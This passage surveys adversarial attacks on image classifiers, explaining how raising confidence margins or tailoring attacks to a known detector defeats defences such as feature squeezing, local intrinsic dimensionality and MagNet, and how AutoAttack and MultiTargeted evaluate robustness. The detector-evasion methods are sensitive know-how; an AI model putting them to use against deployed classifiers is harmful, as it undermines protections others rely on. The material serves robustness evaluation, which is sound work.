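The benchmark also shrinks the images to 224 × 224 pixels, while Zhao and colleagues used 299 × 299. By default, it adds only momentum to attacks that change the loss. Random resizing had made most of the difference for Zhao and colleagues, so if the benchmark ran the logit loss without it, that could explain some of the drop on VGG-16.

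The older percentages therefore predict poorly how well the logit loss works on current versions of these networks, but it still outperforms Po+Trip. On VGG-16, Po+Trip scored 34.4% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 5.0% in the benchmark, both well below the logit loss. Yet in the benchmark, Po+Trip reached its target on the surrogate every time.

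## How margins affect detectors

A detector is meant to flag adversarial inputs before or while the classifier labels them. It scores each input and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. A looser threshold raises both, so researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

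A larger margin makes an adversarial input look more ordinary by some measures and less ordinary by others, so its effect on detection depends on what the detector measures.

### What detectors measure

Take B as the target in the five-class example, and suppose a filter halves any change to the input, as blurring might do to a fine pattern of pixel changes. The smallest changes that reach four margins give:

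| κ | Size of the change | Probability of B | Probability of B after filtering | Label after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 42% | 9% | Y |
| 2 | 3 | 84% | 21% | Y |
| 5 | 4.5 | 99.1% | 55% | B |
| 10 | 7 | 99.99% | 94% | B |

The simplest detectors look for inputs close to a boundary, where confidence is low. According to *AEGIS* (2026), early detectors relied on the assumption that attacks reduce confidence. That assumption holds here at κ = 0, where the model gives B 42% on the adversarial input, compared with 72% for Y on the unchanged input. At κ = 1.3, B also gets 72%, so confidence can't separate the two inputs. At higher κ, the model is more confident on the adversarial input than on the unchanged one.

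Other detectors measure how much the output changes when a filter simplifies the input. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a copy that has fewer colours or smoother pixels. In the example, filtering lowers B's probability by 33 percentage points at κ = 0, 63 at κ = 2 and only 6 at κ = 10. This signal is therefore strongest at a middle margin and very weak at a large one.

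Adversarial images with larger margins usually lie farther from the training data, because the attack changes them more. A detector can estimate this distance with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. Autoencoders tend to rebuild unusual images badly, so a large reconstruction error is suspicious.

A detector can also use statistics of the network's inner layers, such as local intrinsic dimensionality. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an input to its k nearest neighbours in some layer, in increasing order, the estimate is

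−1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k))

The estimate is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. How the estimate changes with the margin is hard to predict, because a larger margin may move the input away from its original neighbours in one layer and into the middle of the target class in another.

### Examples that barely cross the boundary

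A detector tuned on low-margin examples may learn little except that they lie near a boundary. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, trained detectors on examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, apparently with κ = 0, and tested them on other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality gave these results:

| Attack used for the test | Where the attack ends | AUC |
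|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Near the boundary | 0.991 |
| DeepFool | Near the boundary | 0.990 |
| JSMA | Soon after the label changes | 0.984 |
| Projected gradient descent | When the steps run out | 0.763 |
| Fast gradient sign method | After one full step | 0.610 |

The detector worked well on attacks that stop near the boundary and much worse on the other two. A detector trained on the fast gradient sign examples reached 0.972, so those examples weren't inherently hard to detect. The norm alone doesn't explain the difference either, because JSMA limits the number of changed pixels while DeepFool and Boundary Attack limit the L2 distance.

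Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied κ directly. They ran Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on 1,000 images per dataset, without trying to evade the detector. They trained one set of detectors on examples with the same κ as the test, and another on a mixture of all five values. The detection rates were:

| κ | MNIST, same κ | MNIST, mixed κ | CIFAR-10, same κ | CIFAR-10, mixed κ |
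|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 44.8% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 44.8% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 31.1% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 48.9% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell by more than half between κ = 0 and κ = 20, even when the detector was trained on the same margin the attack used. Training on a mixture of margins didn't restore the rate at κ = 20, and it halved the rate at κ = 0. One explanation is that no single rule based on this statistic covers both low and high margins.

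The detection rate also depends on the attack. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, it was 89.2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack but 42.9% for one version of the EAD attack, which also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, likewise found that a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality misses high-confidence adversarial examples, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The detector's developers had tried to evade it with their own attack and took the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. They told Athalye and his co-authors that they hadn't intended local intrinsic dimensionality as a defence.

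A detection rate can also be misleading when the examples come from another model, because it can rise even as more examples get past both the detector and the classifier. On MNIST, Lu, Chen and Yu found that the detector flagged only 26% of such examples at κ = 0, but the classifier labelled nearly all the others correctly, so fewer than 1% got past both. At κ = 40 the detector flagged 36%, but 61% got past both.

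### Unusually high confidence

Yang and colleagues also trained four detectors on examples with κ drawn at random from the odd numbers 1 to 29. They chose this range so that the confidence of the adversarial images would resemble that of ordinary ones. The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Detector | κ = 0 | Mixed κ, 1 to 29 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
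| Mahalanobis distance | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| ML-LOO | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |

The first detector combines the density of training data around an input with how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The third measures how far an input lies from each class's average in the inner layers.

The researchers' own detector, ML-LOO, masks one pixel at a time and records how much the output changes. These changes vary more for adversarial images near a boundary than for ordinary images. At a high margin, this difference fades in the final output, so ML-LOO makes the same measurement on neurons in the middle layers, where the researchers expected some uncertainty to remain.

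All four detectors did best at κ = 50, although none had been trained on examples with such a large κ. Those examples were probably more extreme than most ordinary images, both in confidence and in the inner layers. An attacker who keeps raising κ can therefore pass the point where an adversarial image looks most ordinary.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports the same reversal when the budget grows instead of κ. It tested 14 models and found that low confidence was worse than guessing as a sign of attack, because the attack raised confidence. A score based on how stable the prediction is under small disturbances did better, but when the attack also optimized for stability, this score's AUC fell to 0.09 with a budget of 4/255 and 0.05 with 8/255.

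An AUC of 0.05 means that the attacked image looked less suspicious than the ordinary one in 95% of comparisons. A detector that flagged unusually stable images would have an AUC of 0.95 against the same attack. The attacker could then aim for ordinary stability instead. However, giving more weight to stability, which helped the attack evade the score, also lowered its success rate.

A defender can also use the margin to guarantee that a detector catches every small successful attack. If the difference between any two logits can change by at most L for each unit of L2 distance, a wrong class that starts behind the correct one can lead it by at most Lε after a change of size ε. A detector that flags every input with a margin of Lε or less therefore catches every successful attack of size ε or less.

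This rule also flags ordinary inputs with small margins. In the five-class example, L is 5.5 and the unchanged input has a margin of 1, so the rule flags that input for any ε above 0.18, even though no change smaller than 1 alters the label.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds a detector from margins and limits like L. On MNIST, the detector caught every attack at every budget tested. Its false positive rate was below 3% for budgets up to 0.2, but about 17% at a budget of 1 and 80% at 3. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST required a mean change of 1.36 for the easiest targets, so a detector guaranteed to catch typical attacks would probably reject many ordinary digits. If the defender chooses a smaller budget, an attacker who makes a larger change can reach a margin that the detector accepts.

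### Feature squeezing and visible changes

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 note on a simple version of the method, reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested a version with several filters against larger margins. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of ordinary images and attacked 100 images from each dataset. "Next class" means the class numbered one higher than the correct one. The success rates for Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the mean L2 change in brackets, were:

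| Dataset and κ | Untargeted | Next class | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0% (1.96) | 0% (2.75) | 0% (3.21) |
| MNIST, 20 | 15% (2.47) | 10% (3.42) | 24% (3.98) |
| MNIST, 30 | 64% (3.02) | 67% (3.97) | 91% (4.81) |
| MNIST, 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (4.94) | 100% (5.72) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 32% (0.27) | 0% (0.37) | 0% (0.45) |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 78% (0.71) | 51% (0.90) | 6% (1.01) |
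| CIFAR-10, 50 | 96% (1.42) | 98% (1.95) | 94% (2.13) |
| CIFAR-10, 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (4.71) | 100% (4.96) |

The feature squeezing detector stopped every attack on MNIST at κ = 10, the value used in its original experiments, but almost none at κ = 40. One of its MNIST filters turns every pixel black or white, which removes small changes to pixels that were already black or white. Attacks with larger margins make larger changes to single pixels, and these survive the filter.

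A larger margin also makes the changes easier to see. Judging by the mean changes in the table, an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 could reach 78% within Ge and colleagues' L2 limit of 1.0. On MNIST, where their limit was 3.0, the untargeted attack reached 64% with a mean change of almost that size, but no targeted attack got past the detector with a smaller mean change. A large margin is therefore less useful for a targeted attack if the change must also be hard to see.

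The choice of limit is partly a matter of judgement. Sharma and Chen report minimal visual distortion in their *EAD* examples at κ up to 30 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, though they found the changes more apparent for targeted attacks, especially least-likely-class ones. *EAD* evaded the MNIST detector more often at moderate margins. At κ = 20, its untargeted success rate was 80%, with a mean L2 change of 2.77.

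### MagNet and the middle margins

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses detectors to reject images with large changes. Accepted images then go through a reformer, an autoencoder meant to remove small changes by rebuilding each image before the classifier labels it. The detectors and reformer are meant to work together and learn only from ordinary images, so the defence can't overfit to the margin of particular adversarial examples.

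In the five-class example with B as the target, a reformer that halves the change restores the correct label for κ below 4, and a detector that rejects changes larger than 5 catches examples with κ above 6. Examples with κ between 4 and 6 get past both. Lowering the detector's threshold to 4 would catch these too, but the detector may then reject more ordinary inputs.

Meng and Chen found such a dip on CIFAR-10 when they varied κ from 0 to 100. The reformer lost its effect before the detectors became effective, but MagNet still detected or correctly classified over 80% of the examples at every κ. On MNIST, it did so for more than 99% at every κ from 0 to 40, with no visible dip. The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade MagNet.

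On CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's output before and after the autoencoder. At high margins the two outputs can look identical, because probabilities level off near 100%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 reduces margins of 40 and 20 to 4 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 98% and 88% when there are two classes. At low margins, a high temperature hides the difference. Meng and Chen found that low temperatures worked better for small κ and high temperatures for large κ.

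Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, trained their own copy of MagNet but couldn't reproduce its strongest results. On 1,000 images per dataset, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack did best against the default version at κ = 15 on MNIST (10% success) and κ = 20 on CIFAR-10 (52%). EAD reached 90.2% on MNIST and 79.8% on CIFAR-10, both at κ = 15. MagNet was therefore again most vulnerable at a moderate margin, but on MNIST the choice of attack mattered more than κ.

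Adding detectors that compare outputs lowered *EAD*'s best success rate on MNIST to 55.6%. Larger autoencoders without these detectors improved the defence against Carlini and Wagner's attack over a whole range of margins, but raised *EAD*'s best rate to 94.3%.

The margin at which detection is weakest varies with the detector and the dataset, and it isn't always in the middle. Local intrinsic dimensionality did worst at κ = 30 on MNIST but showed no recovery by κ = 40 on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing kept getting worse up to the largest κ tested. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, two of the four detectors did clearly worst at κ = 0, and the other two did about equally badly at κ = 0 and on the mixture. A defence is likely to be weak at a middle margin when it relies on one signal that fades as the margin increases and another that grows. The location of this weak point also depends on the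 scale of the logits, so a dip at κ = 15 on one network doesn't predict where another network will be weak.

### Attacks designed for a known detector

Raising κ is a general change to an attack and requires no knowledge of the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can instead search directly for inputs that fool the classifier and also get an acceptable detection score. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, compared attackers with different levels of knowledge on ten detectors from seven papers. All their attacks were targeted. For some of the detectors, the results were:

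| Detector | Dataset | Result when the attacker is unaware of it | Mean L2 change with no detector | Mean L2 change for an attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% flagged | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network connected to an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 81% flagged, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random dropout | MNIST | 75% flagged | 2.05 | 3.68 |
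| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% flagged | About 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 3 blur | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | 2.05 | No increase |

The blur detector most clearly separates the effect of a larger margin from the effect of designing the attack around the detector. An attacker who ignored the blur could get past it with high-confidence examples, but these needed about three times the usual change to the image. Including the blur in the attack calculation removed the need for any extra change. Testing only larger margins would therefore have led to the conclusion that blurring forces attackers to make much larger changes.

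Random dropout was the hardest detector to evade. It runs the network repeatedly with different parts switched off and flags inputs whose predictions vary. To evade it, an adversarial example has to work on many slightly different networks, which is similar to transferring to an unseen model. Carlini and Wagner still fooled it 98% of the time, although on MNIST the changes were nearly large enough for people to notice.

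Some detectors failed even without a larger margin or a special attack. One flagged inputs in regions of the last hidden layer where the training data were sparse. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images lay in denser regions than the originals. The network connected to an inner layer had detected 99% of examples from weaker attacks. It did worse in the table because the attack there was stronger, so a high detection rate on one attack is weak evidence of how a detector will handle others.

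A margin is more useful when the attacker knows the type of detector but not its exact parameters. In a test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner made examples on one copy of the inner-layer detector and tried them on another copy trained on different data. Low-confidence examples worked 84% of the time and high-confidence ones 98%, though the mean change to the image was 28% larger for the high-confidence ones. The extra margin made up for differences between the two copies, as it does for differences between classifiers.

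Knowing MagNet's design helped attackers far more than using a large κ. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own autoencoders and designed an attack to fool all of them and the classifier at once. With κ = 1 and random targets, it succeeded against the defender's separately trained MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 changes were 2.25 and 0.45, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 without MagNet. Lu and colleagues' attack, made without knowledge of MagNet, succeeded on only 10% of MNIST images at its best κ, even though any wrong label counted as a success.

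The evidence on feature squeezing depends on how much the attacker may change each pixel. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) presents an attack that defeated one configuration of the detector. Xu and colleagues objected that this attack could alter any pixel by any amount. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, an attack designed for their detector succeeded in 1% of untargeted attempts and no targeted ones.

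Sharma and Chen's results don't contradict this, because the Carlini and Wagner examples that got past the detector on MNIST came from settings where the largest pixel change averaged at least 0.67. Their tests show that a larger margin can defeat feature squeezing when the attacker may change a few pixels a lot, but not that it would do so when no pixel may change by more than 0.3.

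## What a result for one goal says about another

Papers that propose a defence often report its accuracy for only one attack goal. That figure's implications for the other goals depend on which goal the attacks had and whether they succeeded.

If no change within the budget can make the classifier mislabel an input, no targeted attack within that budget can succeed either, because every target class is a wrong label. But an untargeted attack can succeed even when an attack on a particular target class fails. With an L2 budget of 1.5 in the five-class example, an attacker can reach A but not B, C or D. The classifier would appear fully robust when tested against the least-likely class and robust 75% of the time against random targets, yet an untargeted attack would always succeed. The gap can be far larger with more classes. If exactly one of 999 wrong classes were within reach on every image,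 attacks on random targets would succeed about 0.1% of the time and untargeted attacks 100%.

A targeted attack that succeeds on an input also meets the untargeted goal for that input. If targeted attacks succeed on 60% of inputs, an untargeted attacker can cause errors on at least those 60%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) note in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that an attack that can reach chosen targets is stronger than one that can only cause errors, but a defence that resists only chosen targets is weaker than one that resists all errors.

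These inferences are about what an attacker could achieve. When one attack program fails, a better one may still succeed, so even an untargeted test gives only an upper limit on robustness.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.5% for an earlier defence.

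The paper's abstract gives the 27.9% without mentioning that every attack behind it was targeted. The targets were random or least-likely classes, and the attacks took at most 10 steps. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had recommended them for ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only confuse two similar dog breeds. Athalye and the other researchers who then tested the defence replied that the recommendation was meant for evaluating attacks and didn't extend to showing that a defence is secure.

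The defence failed even against targeted attacks. With up to 1,000 steps, Engstrom and colleagues reached a random target on 98.6% of images, and the network labelled only 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correct. The number of steps therefore mattered more than the goal at this budget. In the defence's own evaluation code, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues tested the models that Kannan's group had released, which the group said were not the ones behind the published figure.

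At smaller budgets, the goal makes a large difference. Brendel and colleagues attacked a logit-pairing network that classified small versions of ImageNet photographs. An untargeted attack with an L∞ budget of 0.0015, about a fortieth of 16/255, reduced its accuracy to 42.5%. The median L2 perturbation they needed was 0.09 for untargeted attacks and 0.51 for targeted ones, so at an L2 budget of 0.3 the untargeted attack would succeed on more than half of the images and the targeted attack would fail on more than half.

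### Advice for testing a defence

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which is which. They also suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate doesn't rise. The released logit-pairing models would have failed this check.

An evaluation that uses several attacks should combine their results image by image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another on 30, with 10 images in common. Reported separately, the attacks give accuracies of 60% and 70%. But an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60 images, so the classifier's accuracy is at most 40%.

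Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each wrong class can work better in practice than an untargeted attack, although in theory untargeted attacks should be at least as successful as targeted ones. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the score of another class, and the two can move the input in different directions.

The five-class example shows how an untargeted attack can miss an error. Suppose v can't change and u can't rise above 0.9, as when a pixel is already nearly white. With a budget of 2.1, the attacker can move u anywhere from −2.1 to 0.9, and D is the only wrong class within reach. An untargeted attack that raises the highest wrong logit relative to Y's moves towards A unless it starts below u = −1.33. It finds the error 26% of the time from one random starting point and 69% from four. Four targeted runs, one for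 each wrong class, always find it, because the run aimed at D lowers u from any starting point.

### MultiTargeted

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea into an attack called MultiTargeted:

1. List all the wrong classes, or only the few with the highest logits.
2. Take a class t from the list and start at a random point within the budget.
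3. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class, returning to the permitted region after each step.
4. Count a success if the classifier gives any wrong label, even if it isn't t.
5. Otherwise, take the next class. Go through the list again if time allows.

Each run has a target, but the attack as a whole has the untargeted goal.

If the logits are linear and the permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, running an attack once for each wrong class finds an error whenever one exists. Each run tries to increase the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit. This difference is also linear, so following its slope from any starting point leads to its highest value in the region. An error exists if any of these highest values is above zero. An ordinary untargeted attack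 follows the largest of the differences, which can have several separate peaks, so it may stop at a lower peak and miss the error.

Gowal and colleagues tested this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error was possible, an ordinary attack with two random starts found one 96.2% of the time, but this fell to 92.4% when only one wrong class was within reach. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary attacks are especially likely to overestimate its robustness.

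Real networks aren't linear, but adversarially trained ones tend to be nearly linear close to a given image. Using the same number of gradient steps for both attacks, the researchers measured these accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary untargeted attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

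TRADES is another form of adversarial training. The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but the ordinary attack already used 180 random starts per image, and adding more barely helped. On the first network, one start per target class did better than hundreds of ordinary starts. The MNIST network was much less linear, so trying more starting points helped more there than changing the loss.

MultiTargeted can also change how defences compare. On ImageNet, a network with extra layers for removing noise looked more robust than the same network without them under an ordinary untargeted attack, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. In earlier work, the network with the extra layers had done better against random targets, which may mean that fewer wrong classes were within reach. If so, errors would still be possible but harder for an ordinary attack to find.

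### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made targeted runs part of a standard test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks:

| Attack | Goal of each run | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with a scale-free margin loss | Targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps |
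| FAB, which looks for the smallest change | Targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack, which needs no gradients | Untargeted | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The complete test therefore takes 19 gradient runs, or 1,900 steps, plus the queries. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. FAB uses targets partly to reduce computation, because its untargeted version computes a gradient for every class at every step.

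APGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change at that check.

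For the untargeted goal, the scale-free loss is the normalised margin described earlier, which divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For a target t it is

(logit of t − logit of y) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits)

The targeted version needs a different denominator because a target ranked third could otherwise give a constant loss. In the five-class example, B starts third with a logit of 0, so the untargeted denominator would give (0 − 4) / (4 − 0) = −1. The loss would stay at −1 as long as Y ranked first and B third, so the attack would have no slope to follow. With the targeted denominator, the loss is −4 / 5 = −0.8 and can change as the input changes.

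Croce and Hein's results make it possible to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of choosing targets. Some of the accuracies under APGD were:

| Defence | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, scale-free | Targeted, scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation training | 71.4% | 49.4% | 37.5% |
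| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.7% | 44.5% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, a replacement for cross-entropy training | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% |

In the fourth row, changing the loss exposed almost all the errors by itself. In the second, targets removed another 12 percentage points.

Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD reduced accuracy more than untargeted APGD with the same type of loss in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points. Targeted FAB did better than untargeted FAB in 29 of 32 cases. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks, because they had nine runs and the untargeted ones had five. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better, as they had in Gowal and colleagues' test.

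The full AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 non-random defences. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein used untargeted losses instead, and cross-entropy worked best. An attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class after the label has changed, so the input is more likely to stay misclassified when the defence's output varies. They left out FAB because its examples end so close to the decision boundary that a small variation can restore the correct label.

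No single loss works best on every network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found a margin loss the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy sometimes did better. Attacks that used cross-entropy and a margin loss in the same run were always stronger than attacks that used only one of them.

### Rounding errors under each goal

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied how rounding affects cross-entropy attacks before and after they succeed. Rounding causes problems for untargeted attacks at one of these stages and for targeted attacks at the other.

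Suppose every logit in the five-class example is multiplied by 200. A then trails Y by 200, so its probability is about e^(−200), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss on Y is therefore zero, and an untargeted attack can't start. An attack targeting D can start, because the loss on D has a derivative of about −1 with respect to D's logit. But once D leads by a wide margin, this derivative also rounds to zero.

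The researchers' remedy is to multiply the logits by c = t/Δ before each step, where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits and t is a number they choose. They want the useful part of the gradient to be as large as possible compared with the rounding error. If p₁ is the probability of the top class after this scaling, the four cases are:

| Stage of the attack | Quantity to make large | Best choice of t |
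|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, before success | c(1 − p₁) | A middle value |
| Untargeted, after success | c · p₁ | As large as rounding allows |
| Targeted, before success | c(p₁ − probability of the target) | As large as rounding allows |
| Targeted, after success | c(1 − p₁) | A middle value |

In the first and last cases, a small t makes c small, while a large t pushes p₁ so close to 1 that the product shrinks. At the start of the five-class example, the best t for an untargeted attack is about 1.2. In the other two cases, a larger t helps until the probability of the label in the loss rounds to zero.

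On one CIFAR-10 network, a 100-step attack with ordinary cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 67.96%. Accuracy was 65.96% under an earlier version of the method that fixed t at 1, 65.95% under the version that chooses the best t at each step, and 65.87% under AutoAttack. Almost all the improvement over cross-entropy therefore came from rescaling the logits rather than from refining t.

A single well-scaled attack can still miss many errors. One adversarially trained network kept 47.1% accuracy under the new loss but only 39.8% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues ran only untargeted experiments, so the targeted half of their analysis remains untested.

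### When some errors matter more than others

AutoAttack and MultiTargeted count every wrong label equally, but many defenders care much more about some mistakes than others. In malware detection, for example, they may only need to stop malicious programs from passing as harmless.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) addresses this with a table of costs. Each entry gives the harm done when an attacker makes the model label an input of one class as another, with zero for mistakes that don't matter. An input is certified as robust if a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget can give a harmful class a higher score than the correct one. The robust error is the share of inputs without such a proof, among inputs from classes for which some mistake is harmful. The robust cost also accounts for how harmful each possible mistake is.

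Suppose, in the five-class example, that mistaking Y for B has a cost of 1, mistaking it for C has a cost of 10, and the other mistakes have a cost of zero. With an L2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can reach A, but the robust error is zero because that mistake has no cost. With a budget of 2.1, the attacker can also reach B, so the robust error is 100% and the robust cost is 1.

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same kind of cost table to a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. The method is meant to prevent high-cost mistakes while keeping overall accuracy similar.

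Such certificates need a separate guarantee for each target. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes how to get one from the correct class's logit minus the target's. Earlier methods find a linear function that never exceeds this difference within the budget. If the function's lowest value there is above zero, the target can't overtake the correct class. Repeating the test at different budgets finds the largest one with a guarantee.

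In the five-class example the logits are linear, so the guaranteed L2 distances are 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D. The smallest, 1, is the guarantee against any error. Reaching C actually requires a distance of 5, because C's logit must also exceed A's.

*PROVEN* extends worst-case guarantees to random noise. At 99.99% confidence, it could certify noise up to about 75% larger than the worst-case guarantee allowed. The larger limit doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose the rare changes that cause an error.

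A cost table addresses the complaint about dog breeds better than random targets do. If five of 999 wrong classes are dangerous, a random target is one of them only about 0.5% of the time. A tester can instead aim runs at those five classes and count a success only if the final label is one of them. But the costs depend on how someone plans to use the classifier, so two defences tested with different tables aren't comparable.

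### What RobustBench reports

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses the untargeted goal. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it then covered more than 120 defended models and gave each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack. The estimate matters because a stronger or more specialised attack can find errors that AutoAttack misses.

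Neither figure measures how often an attack reaches a random, least-likely or especially harmful target class. AutoAttack uses targeted runs only to find errors, and any wrong label they produce lowers the score.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) still describes AutoAttack as widely adopted, but cites criticism that the changes it makes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. A RobustBench score therefore doesn't show how well a classifier would do with a detector in front of it.
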